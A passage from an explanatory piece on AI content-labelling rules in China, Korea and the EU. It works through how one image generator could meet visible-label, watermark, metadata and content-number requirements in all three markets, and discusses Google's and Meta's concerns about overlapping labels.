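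Qian sees a need for international coordination on provenance standards because Chinese users can generate content with overseas tools and post it on Chinese platforms. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, calls for technical protocols like those of ISO, since laws alone do not ensure that companies implement them consistently. It also warns that standards can favour large firms if the standards are not open and cheap to adopt. A small image generator, for instance, needs free software that writes the correct metadata as well as a published specification.

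### One image generator in three markets

Suppose a company offers the same image generator to the public in China, Korea and the EU, and has signed the EU Code's section for providers. Users can make and download cartoon dragons and realistic pictures of flooded stations. The company wants one design that satisfies every rule.

| Requirement | Single design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | "AI生成 / AI-generated" on every picture, at the Chinese minimum size | Stacks |
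| Notice that the service uses AI | On screen before and during use | Stacks |
| Watermark and public detector | For pictures from all three markets | Stacks |
| Metadata | Chinese entry and signed C2PA record in every file | Possible conflict |
| Content number | In every file | Stacks in the file, but account records need separate handling |
| Copies without a visible label | Not available | Stacks, but customers lose an option |
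| Dealings with authorities | Chinese filing; Korean representative if the company is large enough | Separate |

The company can meet most of the requirements together, but the resulting design is stricter than it needs to be for any one market. European users, for example, would see a label in Chinese characters on a cartoon dragon, although EU law does not require the generator to add any visible label.

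Professional customers would object most to a single design for all three markets. The company would have to follow Korea's rule for realistic pictures everywhere, so it could not supply advertising studios in Shanghai and Paris with copies that have no visible label, although Chinese and EU law would allow it. The company could avoid this with a setting for each market, but that would mean giving up the single design.

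The possible conflict arises because the Chinese Standard allows only one implicit label in a file's metadata. A signed version of the Chinese entry would probably not serve both purposes, because the EU Code requires a time stamp where the system knows the time and a common metadata standard that other companies' software can read. Unless the Chinese authorities accept both records in the same file, the cautious solution is to write the Chinese entry for the Chinese service and the C2PA record for the other two.

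Using a watermark without a record works within one country, but platforms abroad may look for the record. The watermark might survive, but a platform would still need the right detector and a reason to use it.

The content number may count as personal data in the EU if the company can link it to a user's account, even though outsiders cannot interpret it. To avoid this, the company could give European pictures random numbers and keep no link to users' accounts. It would then need to keep different records in China, where the rule is partly meant to make content traceable.

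Some compliance work remains separate however far the rules converge. For example, Qian notes that a public AI service in China must complete a filing before launch.

BowerGroupAsia describes two strategies for companies in the Indo-Pacific. They can apply the strictest rules everywhere, usually those of China or India, or comply market by market and duplicate much of the work. With the EU included, no single law is strictest, because each jurisdiction is strictest on a different point. A company would probably do best with a common watermark and detector, and labels and metadata that change by market.

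### The warnings from Google and Meta

Besides objecting to the cost of compliance, Google and Meta worry that the rules could confuse people. Massin, who heads Google's public policy work with the EU institutions, fears that too many "overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures" would make it harder for people to understand what they see. Meta (2026) shares this worry and wants transparency measures to make things clearer.

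The station picture, for example, could carry a bilingual label from the generator, the EU icon from a business in Germany that posts it, and the platform's own AI notice. Viewers would then see three labels for the same fact and might wonder whether each means something different.

Neither company gives evidence in its statement that several labels confuse people more than one does, and both would benefit from lighter duties. Platforms also add to the number of labels. Meta announced its own approach to labelling AI content in February 2024, two and a half years before Article 50 applied. But the worry about confusion is reasonable, since people in the experiments on visible labels drew wrong conclusions from a single label.

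Fewer laws would not necessarily mean fewer labels, because each platform could still design its own. A platform could also read the marks in a file and combine their information into one notice. Google and Meta say they want interoperable solutions, and they are well placed to build such a notice because they run YouTube and Instagram.
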